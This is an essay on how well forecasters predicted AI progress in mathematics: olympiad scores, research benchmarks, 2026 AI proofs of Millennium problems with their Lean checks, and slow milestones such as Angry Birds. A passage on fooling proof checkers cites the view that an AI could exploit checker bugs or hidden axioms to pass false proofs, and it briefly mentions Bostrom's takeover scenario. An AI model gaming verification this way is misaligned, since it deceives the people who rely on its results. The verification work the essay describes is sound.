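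| Problem | Topic | Rating | OpenAI and DeepMind | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five of the six had difficulty ratings of 25 or less, for only the second time since 2000. The remaining problem was one of only three in that period rated 50.

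The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40 for difficulty, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so none was hard but perhaps within reach. Solving the first five problems showed no higher level of ability than before, and failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Burnham concluded that the exam could not show whether the new models had new abilities.

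Burnham also read the proofs, in case the ratings were misleading. Problem 1 concerns lines that cover a triangle of points. A person can notice that with four or more lines, one must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and repeating the step reduces the problem to three lines. Chen's solution makes this reduction in a sentence, whereas the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham thinks the models lack spatial intuition and compensated with more thinking time.

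Problem 3 was the hardest problem the models solved. It gives a divisibility condition that holds for every pair of positive integers. The obvious first step is to try prime numbers, which makes the rest of the problem tractable. The models' proofs took the same approach as Chen's.

Even finding the right answer to problem 6 was difficult, and no language model found it. A solver must find an arrangement much better than the one behind the natural first guess of 4048, then prove that no other arrangement is better. Burnham wrote that this takes abstraction, creativity and many steps all at once.

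He concluded that the gold medals were mainly evidence of reliability. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. No program can check a proof written in ordinary language, so the models had to check their own arguments.

The tests of public models support him. Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 proofs per problem and pick one to submit by comparing them in a knockout tournament. Two judges then marked the anonymized winning proof. GPT-5 averaged 16 points over four such runs, three short of a bronze medal. One judge looked at some of the unfiltered proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament. The models could therefore sometimes write a good proof, but rarely on the first attempt.

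The experimental models probably did more than make fewer mistakes on problem 2, since neither public model earned a point on it in any of the four runs. Specialised programs could already solve many geometry problems, but the experimental models were language models working without such a program. Human difficulty ratings are also an imperfect guide to how hard a problem is for a model. GPT-5 got almost full marks on problem 5, rated 15, but only a third of the marks on problem 1, rated 5.

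The score required for gold rises when the paper is easy, so an easy paper does not make gold easy for a student. In 2025, a contestant who lost one point across the first five problems needed some credit on problem 6 to win gold. The 2025 paper did suit a system that could solve medium problems without errors but could make no progress on a very hard one.

### Whether people had overrated gold

Christiano wrote in 2022 that most of his 8% estimate came from the chance that one of the four exam papers would happen to suit a machine. A commenter on his post thought he was still too pessimistic. The commenter had won a silver medal in 2016 and served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, which people consider a harder version of the IMO.

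The commenter mainly argued that the IMO jury doesn't reject a problem because a computer could solve it by long calculation, as long as the calculation would take a good student more than a few hours by hand. A program that solved geometry problems by algebra could therefore score 14 points on a paper with two geometry problems. It would then need to solve the easiest combinatorics problem and one algebra or number theory problem to have a chance of gold. On the 2015 paper, special-purpose methods might solve everything except problem 6 and earn 35 points "without having capabilities remotely enough" for that problem's combinatorics.

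Ten years after that paper, two AI models each scored 35 points, failing only on Problem 6, a combinatorics problem. The comment was made before the result, so it is better evidence than a later claim that gold had always been easy. The commenter was wrong about the method, because both models wrote ordinary proofs and OpenAI's model was general-purpose.

The gold medal result supports the explanation that the task was easier than forecasters thought. Christiano had said that an AI winning gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, so he saw it as a sign of much broader ability. He planned to raise his estimate by less if the winner could not solve the hardest problems, and in 2025 those problems went unsolved.

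He also warned that the result would be weak evidence of how well trends predict progress, because automatic theorem proving had attracted little investment and had hardly any trend to extend. That lack of earlier effort may still have made his forecast too low, much as weak early scores on MATH misled forecasters.

The 2026 results limit how much of the AI models' performance can be attributed to an easy exam. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) describes tests of eight public models on that year's problems. The table shows the marks of four of these models and the median mark of the human contestants.

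| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 |
| Human median | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | |

Cline, which sells the coding tool that ran the models, scored them generously. It had AI models mark the proofs and kept each model's best mark on each problem from several attempts, so the totals are weak evidence of what a model can do in one try. But Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's perfect scores came from official marking, and an investor who gave the problems to four other systems reported 42 points for each.

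At least half the contestants scored zero on problems 3 and 6, but the best systems solved both. The unusually uneven difficulty of the 2025 paper may explain that year's gold medals, but it cannot explain the full marks in 2026. The weaker models in Cline's test lost most of their points on problems 2, 3 and 6, which were also the hardest for people. This is the pattern we would expect if the problems tested mathematical ability rather than some quirk that machines could exploit.

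Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are open-weight models, which anyone can download. If Cline's scores are roughly right, an open model reached gold level by July 2026, the median date Metaculus forecasters gave in October 2024. So forecasts made after AlphaProof's silver were fairly accurate, and the large misses date from 2022 or earlier.

### The Putnam competition

The AI Impacts surveys asked about a different contest, the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to match the best entrants in 2051. Alexander reports that by 2022 the median forecast had moved to 2027. Forecasts for most milestones in the survey moved much less and in the other direction, and the median change was a delay of three years.

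The start-up Axiom tested its system AxiomProver on the 6 December 2025 exam. An official proctor sent the company each half of the exam after the session for that half had begun. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the system proved eight of the 12 problems in Lean before the exam ended and the other four later. Lean rules out lenient marking, and Axiom published the proofs, so readers can check whether the formal statements match the original problems.

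Whether this met the survey's standard depends on how strictly the time limit applies. Twelve correct proofs are a perfect score, which no entrant can beat, but human entrants cannot keep working after the exam ends. The eight proofs finished in the allotted time may or may not match the best students' results. If the late proofs count, the 2016 forecast was about 25 years too late and the 2022 forecast was a little over one year too late.

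Axiom's mathematicians compared the system's proofs with their own attempts and found that they and the system often had difficulty with different problems. Two of the most approachable problems used simple calculus, but a fact obvious from a graph took a lot of Lean code to prove. Problem A5 has a natural argument that fits into a couple of paragraphs, but the system's proof ran to 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes.

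AxiomProver also solved problems that the staff had expected it to fail. Problem A3 is a game in which two players take turns changing the digits of a string without repeating an earlier string. Searching every possible game would be hopeless, but the second player has a winning strategy that hardly depends on the opponent's moves. The mathematicians thought they had been a bit lucky that the problem had such a simple solution. Almost no one in the office could solve Problem A6, which is about how often 2 divides certain numbers in a sequence. One person had the right idea but could not finish the proof. AxiomProver finished its proof in five hours, using a clumsy approach that no person would choose.

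A difficulty rating based on human results can overstate or understate how hard a problem is for a machine. Some hard-looking problems have a short solution or can be solved by lengthy calculation, which favours a machine. This supports the explanation that the task was easier than it looked for particular problems, but that explanation is harder to apply to a whole olympiad paper that includes counting, geometry, matrices and calculus.

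### New contests and new research questions

Balunovic and colleagues' MathArena project tested models on several contests within days of the problems' release. On the February 2025 HMMT, models from before September 2024 scored below 10%, while later models that reason at length before answering scored much higher. Some of these later models came out before the contest, so they could not have trained on its problems.

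Scores also depended heavily on how answers were judged. GPT-5 averaged 91% on the four contests that required only a final answer, but 38% on the IMO, which required proofs. Some of the gap is because the IMO problems are harder. But a model can also reach a correct number by spotting a pattern or trying many cases, and a marker gives little or no credit for that in a proof. A forecaster who looked only at final-answer contests would have overestimated how close public models were to a gold medal in mid-2025.

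By 2026 contests no longer distinguished between the best models. The official juries of the Putnam and of the Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest for university students, had agreed to mark AI entries in 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that MathArena has since retired all its contest tests because scores had become too high and the problems were no longer new.

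The project now takes questions from recent research papers. For its final-answer test, a language model reads the abstracts of new papers and rejects about 95% of them. It then turns the main result of each remaining paper into a question with one definite answer. After an automatic check, a person reviews every question. The models being tested may run calculations but have no internet access, so they cannot look up the paper. The project releases a new edition most months and drops each one after three months.

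In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.5% of that edition correctly, then 91.5% in September and 90.4% in October. Dekoninck and colleagues found that models usually score about the same on editions from before and after the models' release, so leaked answers probably add little to the scores.

A second test measures the reliability that Burnham saw in the IMO proofs. Models are asked to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. When the project introduced the test in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have found a proof. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of its 168 responses to the August edition. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said in the other 91 that it could not prove the statement.

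Models do much worse when they have to prove new research results in Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in September, at 47.2%, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8%. A human reviewer keeps only results with proofs that a model could reasonably write in Lean, and without that selection, models score close to zero.

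## Open mathematical problems with no answer key

Olympiad setters write a solution to every problem before the contest begins, but an open problem has no known solution, so a model can't have learned the answer in training or matched an answer key by luck. Successes on open problems are therefore the hardest to attribute to an easy benchmark.

A forgotten paper may already contain the answer to an open problem. The technology news site TechSpot notes that AI companies have faced criticism when their systems reproduced existing mathematical work. Someone else may also be close to a solution, and their method may become known before the result does. One mathematician alleged that this happened with the first famous problem solved in autumn 2026.

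### From Navier-Stokes to VP ≠ VNP

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, and no AI had solved a well-known open problem without help. In May an OpenAI model became the first to do so when it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) treats this as the start of an extraordinary half-year.

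In September OpenAI announced that a model had solved a Millennium problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, and the model proved that it can. In Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, a mathematician compared the event to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov.

The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found a breakdown in the Euler equations, a simpler version without friction. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress that week and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied it and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently, by totally different means. Even if Buckmaster is right, OpenAI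 took only a method from the pair, who had announced only the Euler result, so the model still had to do the rest.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch counted solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to OpenAI, the model worked for an average of three hours on each result (Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026).

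On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He released a short note and 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean instead of a conventional paper. Mathematicians had started taking this approach with the Navier-Stokes problem. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that they were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people could follow.

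Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This problem dates from the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. It compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 grid, each formula has more than two billion billion terms. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but VP ≠ VNP means that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

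On 4 December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one such space, while the accompanying papers say there are infinitely many.

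### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *x*, roughly one number in ln(*x*) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is a claim about how closely the primes keep to this average. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the simplest version, which is that the number of primes up to *n* is very close to what it would be if each number *x* had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than the square root of *n*.

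Adding up these chances for the numbers up to one million gives about 78,627 primes. The true number is 78,498, so the error is 129, well below 1,000, the square root of one million. Computers had checked the pattern up to very large numbers, but no amount of counting could rule out a large deviation further on.

Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the Riemann zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis says that these other points all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Until October 2026, mathematicians knew only that these real parts lie between 0 and 1, and could not rule out values arbitrarily close to either end. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved that they differ from 1/2 by at most 3/8. Aaronson thought this already gave most of the hypothesis's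 consequences for number theory. Human experts have worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

### How a proof checker could be fooled

Nobody can read 17 million lines of code, so confidence in Alpöge's proof depends on Lean. Eight days before he released it, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explained what can go wrong when a proof is checked this way.

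The code may prove a different theorem from the one in the title. Xena gives a short Lean statement that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement is false. No proof of it would pass, so this mistake is harmless, but one that made the statement easier to prove would be dangerous, because a proof could then pass without establishing the intended theorem.

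About 290 of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean code, but in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. Xena expected the remaining code to pass its tests, but nobody had run them systematically.

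The code may also contain a hidden assumption, because a programmer can declare any claim to be an axiom and then use it without proof. Finally, the checker itself may have a bug. Lean had one in 2026 that affected its soundness (its guarantee against accepting false proofs), and Aaronson noted that earlier bugs had allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws.

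Volunteers checked the Riemann proof for each of these problems within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports the outcome, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists individual tests.

| Possible failure | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent tools compared it with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics | Exact match |
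| Someone altered the library's definitions | Sutherland compared more than 8,000 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
| Hidden assumption | Lean listed every axiom the theorem depends on | Only the three standard ones |
| Bug in the checker | Volunteers ran several checkers by different programmers, in different programming languages | All accepted the proof |
| Code that tampers with the checking | The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute anything | No route for tampering |

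The first check is strong because Mathlib's statement was older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, and number theorists had vetted it. The statement is two lines long, so many people can read it. The check is rarely this easy. For the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, Xena found that the statement alone needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

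Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is consistent. These formal proofs answer the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed. Some older versions of these programs could not process the proof, but only because they didn't support one of its features. Sutherland's tests of Anthropic's work were not fully independent, because he ran them with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool. But dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

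Aaronson also pointed out that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October had no Lean code.

Other critics accept that the code is valid but object to calling it a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's note read "like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code gave a reason to take it seriously. The objection matters a great deal for what mathematicians gain from the result, but less for whether an AI system could find a valid argument. It would matter for forecasting only where the question required human acceptance, as some did.

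### The Riemann forecasts

Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that, days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus for when someone would resolve the Riemann hypothesis was 2035. In July it had been in the 2040s. Häggström and Williams both report that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050, which Williams describes as speculation about an AI-assisted proof.

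The Metaculus dates make forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. Many people enter a forecast once and don't update it, so the displayed median is partly out of date. For this reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, assumes the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

New forecasts missed too. After Navier-Stokes, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked superforecasters whether another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. According to Williams, they gave it a 10% chance, for a Brier score of 0.81. Claude itself put the chance of success at 0.05% when asked about a 40-day window, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

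Specialists had some reason for doubt. In August, Anthropic had announced that a research version of Claude working on the Riemann hypothesis had instead improved a bound on a related problem. Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, saw no way for those approaches to settle the hypothesis. He may well have been right, since Alpöge traces his proof to ideas that appeared in October.

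A few forecasts did better. In June 2026, 85 people on Manifold put the chance that an AI program would resolve the Riemann hypothesis before 2035 at 42%, according to the aggregator Coinrithm. In February, a smaller market in Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of a proof by 2028 at 25%, mostly from a collaboration between people and AI. A commenter on Aaronson's blog reminded readers that he had bet a penny on a proof by the end of 2027.

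A human proof would also have counted for the Metaculus question, and one may exist. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with other mathematicians a draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI, though he says it is far from ready. If it holds up, part of the forecasters' error was underestimating how close human mathematicians were to a proof.

### The Millennium questions and the survey item

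Forecasts about AI and the Millennium problems are harder to score because their terms differ so much. The Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is worded broadly. Metaculus' stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), excludes human help and requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports an FRI panel's answers to a question that counted substantial help from AI as enough. The table gives the Metaculus forecasts as of November 2025.

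| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Position after the 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve the next Millennium problem? | 230 | 38% | Yes, if Navier-Stokes counts |
| When will anyone solve the next one? | 61 | September 2031 | About five years early |
| When will an AI do so independently and have the proof published in a journal? | 20 | June 2035 | Depends on a journal |
| Will AI solve one or substantially help by 2030? (LEAP) | 277 experts | 20% | Depends on the Clay Institute |

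For the second question, the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to February 2036, so the September 2026 result came two years before the start of that range. The third question's forecast is weak evidence of what people believed. Its median was October 2039 in late 2024 and December 2033 in January 2025, when only 14 people had answered. With so few forecasters, a couple of new answers can move the median by years.

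The answer to LEAP's question depended largely on the prize rules. The Clay Institute recognises a solution only after publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed for FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, saw that this practically ruled out 2027, and put the chance at 2%. He will probably be right, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. For 2030 he said 40%, twice the panel's median. He was most influenced by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. OpenAI's solution came about 20 months later. In June 2025, by contrast, the Clay Institute's president had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

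Many panelists who gave high probabilities cited gold medals at the IMO and rising FrontierMath scores. Those who gave low probabilities often replied that contest problems need only known techniques, while Millennium problems need deep new concepts. If the contest and benchmark scores had not reflected real mathematical ability, the first group should have done badly.

Some forecasters expected a solution soon. In July 2025, traders in a Manifold market reproduced in Mantic's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 55% chance to the years 2025 to 2029. Forecasters were right over a shorter period on an earlier Metaculus question, clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. They gave a 1% chance to a solution before July 2025, and none came.

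The oldest forecast of this kind is in the AI Impacts surveys, which asked researchers when AI would prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. Their forecast was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. AI reached this milestone in 2026, with OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture and the results that followed, 40 years earlier than the first forecast and 11 years earlier than the second.

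The survey item could still delay that verdict, because it describes a system that thinks of such theorems itself, as well as proving them routinely and autonomously. OpenAI's model worked on problems people had already posed. The August result comes closer, because Claude chose its own direction after failing at its assigned task. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who later ran the checks on the Riemann proof, called the result evidence that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

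### Did AI pick the easy problems?

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems in October, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9%. A sceptic can argue that these problems happened to be easy for a machine, and that the public heard about them but not the other 3,600.

Suppose a given model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each of 4,000 famous problems. The chance that it would solve at least one would be 98%, and people would then learn that AI had solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A forecaster who had predicted beforehand that it would solve one particular problem would almost certainly have been wrong.

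In July an AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg thought this a much smaller achievement than a proof would have been and said it mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials". A machine can search far more of them than a person can.

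But 9% is high for one attempt of a few hours on questions that nobody had answered. Selection doesn't undermine the survey's milestone, because human mathematicians also choose problems they think they can solve. The selection argument is strongest against the broader conclusion that AI can now solve any problem of similar reputation.

One could reasonably ask whether AI achieved earlier results by "selectively picking off" famous problems that suited it, as Mowshowitz's post on the Riemann proof puts it. The Riemann proof is harder to dismiss this way. Shortly after the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that it was the one mathematical result people had named in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

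There is some support for this. Häggström recalls Sutherland saying in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI capable of proving the Riemann hypothesis. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI takes over the solar system to get enough computing power for the proof, although Bostrom used the hypothesis as an example of a hard goal and not as a forecast. Häggström also meant to cite a 2019 blog post by Scott Alexander, but he had misremembered it and found that it was about P versus NP.

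Six Millennium problems were open at the start of 2026, all named 26 years earlier, and AI solved two of them within three months. Singling out those two involves some selection, because if AI had solved P versus NP first, people could have said that it was the one everyone had named. But choosing the best two of six is a much milder form of selection than choosing 372 of 4,000. It is unknown how many times the companies tried and failed to solve the other four.

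Someone on social media suggested instead that a problem solved sooner than expected may simply have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky works on the risks of advanced AI, conceded the point but replied that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, it may be time to worry that radically more efficient AI algorithms are also easier to find than expected.

His reply works only if the two kinds of problem are alike. Häggström thinks they are, because mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything that can be definitely tested. An AI algorithm can be tested, but a proper test may take an expensive training run, whereas one of the checkers went through the whole Riemann proof in under four minutes. Williams also thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming,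 and that the same models may struggle to plan a wedding.

It is also unclear in what sense the problem was easy. Mathematicians had tried to solve it for 167 years. In March 2026 Tao said they prized it because a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description fits a new connection. He wrote that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need, though he expects others to simplify it greatly. If they shorten it to a few dozen pages, the case that the problem was easier than it looked will be much stronger.

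### How much Alpöge contributed

OpenAI's October results mostly came from single prompts. The Riemann proof was a collaboration, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says it "seems to have required the expertise of the human guiding it", unlike other recent AI results.

In his note, Alpöge divides the credit between himself and Claude. He thought of combining two quite different ideas that both appeared in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the right setting for combining them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One example he gives is Claude's choice of how many theta lifts, a standard construction in number theory, to chain together. Claude suggested the square root of the length of the sum they were studying, so a sum over a million numbers would need a chain of a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians,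 and says there were dozens of such moments.

His timeline runs 41 days, from one of OpenAI's results on 6 October to 16 November. The proof also drew on that result, which came from a rival company's model, and its argument derives from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis.

The August attempt shows roughly what Claude did without an expert. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude first tried 650 ideas, used 31 million tokens (fragments of text) over two sessions, and ended with the partial result. The comparison suggests that Alpöge's guidance was important, but he also had OpenAI's October results to build on and may have had a stronger model.

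Almost everything known about the division of labour comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, though his account is not an obvious attempt to claim credit for himself. By his account, the proof easily meets a standard such as LEAP's, which requires that AI substantially assisted, but fails Metaculus's stricter requirement that the system operate independently. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof is more likely to meet the stricter requirement, if Bubeck's version of events is correct.

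## Milestones that arrived later than forecast

People who list surprising milestones from memory mostly list ones that arrived earlier than forecast, because it isn't news when a forecast date passes without a result. A fairer sample is a complete set of forecasts that someone recorded and later scored, including the failures.

Levermore compared the 32 tasks in the 2016 AI Impacts survey with what AI could do by February 2023. Eight of them had a median forecast date within five and a half years of the survey. He judged that AI had managed four of these: playing poker, sorting long lists, answering simple factual questions, and grouping images of unfamiliar objects. It had not managed to beat the best StarCraft II players, beat the best Angry Birds players, learn Atari games from 20 minutes of play, or fold laundry. It had also managed six tasks with a median forecast date of 2026, such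 as transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs. In total he counted ten successes, while the respondents' answers implied about nine.

The list therefore had roughly as many early arrivals as late ones, and none of its tasks required a score on a static test set. Levermore's verdicts are partly subjective, and he thought the true count could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He found that AI had progressed faster than the respondents expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. The balance has shifted since 2023, because AI reached the survey's mathematics milestones decades early, at least on a generous reading.

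Even a list of forecasts that is scored in full can over-represent milestones that arrive early. In January 2026, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) published ten predictions for the year, and it scored them all in August. By then, AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of the predictions, but no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. The newsletter noted that it chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

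### Forty years to a chess champion

The best-known late milestone is in chess. In 1957, Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and he published the forecast the following year with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. It came true only when Deep Blue won in 1997, after about four times as long as they had allowed. Programs were still far from that level in 1978, ten years after the deadline, when David Levy, who had never been close to world champion, won his bet that no program would beat him.

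Chess has a clear winner and no answer key, and a program can practise it easily. Researchers also worked on it for decades, so the delay was more likely due to a lack of computing power than to neglect. No computer of the 1960s could come near Deep Blue's speed.

### Angry Birds

In the video game Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltering in structures of wood, ice and stone. The player chooses the angle and power of each shot, and when to trigger some birds' special abilities. The player completes a level by destroying every pig, and scores more for doing more damage and using fewer birds.

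Researchers have held AIBIRDS, an annual competition for programs that play Angry Birds, since 2012. People beat the programs at the first competition, in Sydney. The organiser, Jochen Renz, contrasted the game with chess, where everything is clearly defined. In Angry Birds "you have no idea what will happen," he said in The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds, man triumphs over machine*.

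Respondents to the 2016 survey were told that the competition's goal was for AI to play new levels better than the best human players. Those who gave dates put a 10% chance on this happening by 2018, 50% by 2020 and 90% by 2022. When Alexander graded the survey, this was the only forecast whose 90% date had passed without success. Later forecasters were hardly more cautious. In 2019, 24 researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues gave a median 90% chance of success within ten years. The new date in the 2022 survey was 2024, earlier than for any other task on the list.

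In Metaculus' *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016), 70 forecasters gave AI a 60% chance of winning the 2017 match against people. AI did not win, so the forecast had a Brier score of 0.36.

*The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) reports that 45 people and the four best programs each had ten minutes to play four new Angry Birds levels. All but one of the people outscored every program. The best person scored 178,290 points, and the best program, which solved three levels, scored 73,540.

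The competition also shows how a fixed test could have misled observers. Entrants could practise on 42 levels from the original game, and the organisers scored each program on both those levels and new ones.

| Program | Points on the 42 known levels | Points on eight new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Datalab | 2,007,850 | 483,750 |
| PlanA+ | 1,576,200 | 455,110 |
| AngryBNU | 1,382,540 | 0 |
| BamBirds | 1,016,880 | 307,890 |

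AngryBNU, which used deep reinforcement learning (a neural network learning by trial and error), beat four of the other nine entrants on the known levels but solved none of the new ones in two rounds. Stephenson and colleagues suspect it had trained too heavily on the levels it knew. Someone who saw only the results on known levels would have thought deep learning was making good progress at the game. The easy-benchmark explanation is correct for AngryBNU, and testing on unseen levels is part of the reason the milestone looks so late.

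Little had changed several years later. *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the competition's website as saying that no deep-learning program had ever reached the semi-finals and that none of the best programs came close to good human players. A Metaculus listing (2024) gives forecasters' median date for AI beating the best human players as 31 January 2026, more than five years after the 2016 survey's median.

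### Did anyone make a serious attempt?

Since 2012, more than 60 teams have tried to build programs that play Angry Birds well, according to Xue, Pinto and colleagues in *Science Birds Novelty*. With money from the US military's research agency DARPA and the Army Research Office, Xue's group built an open-source version of the game to test how programs cope with unexpected changes, such as an upside-down level. Six teams entered a contest on it in 2021, including groups with members from the TikTok owner ByteDance and the Palo Alto Research Center.

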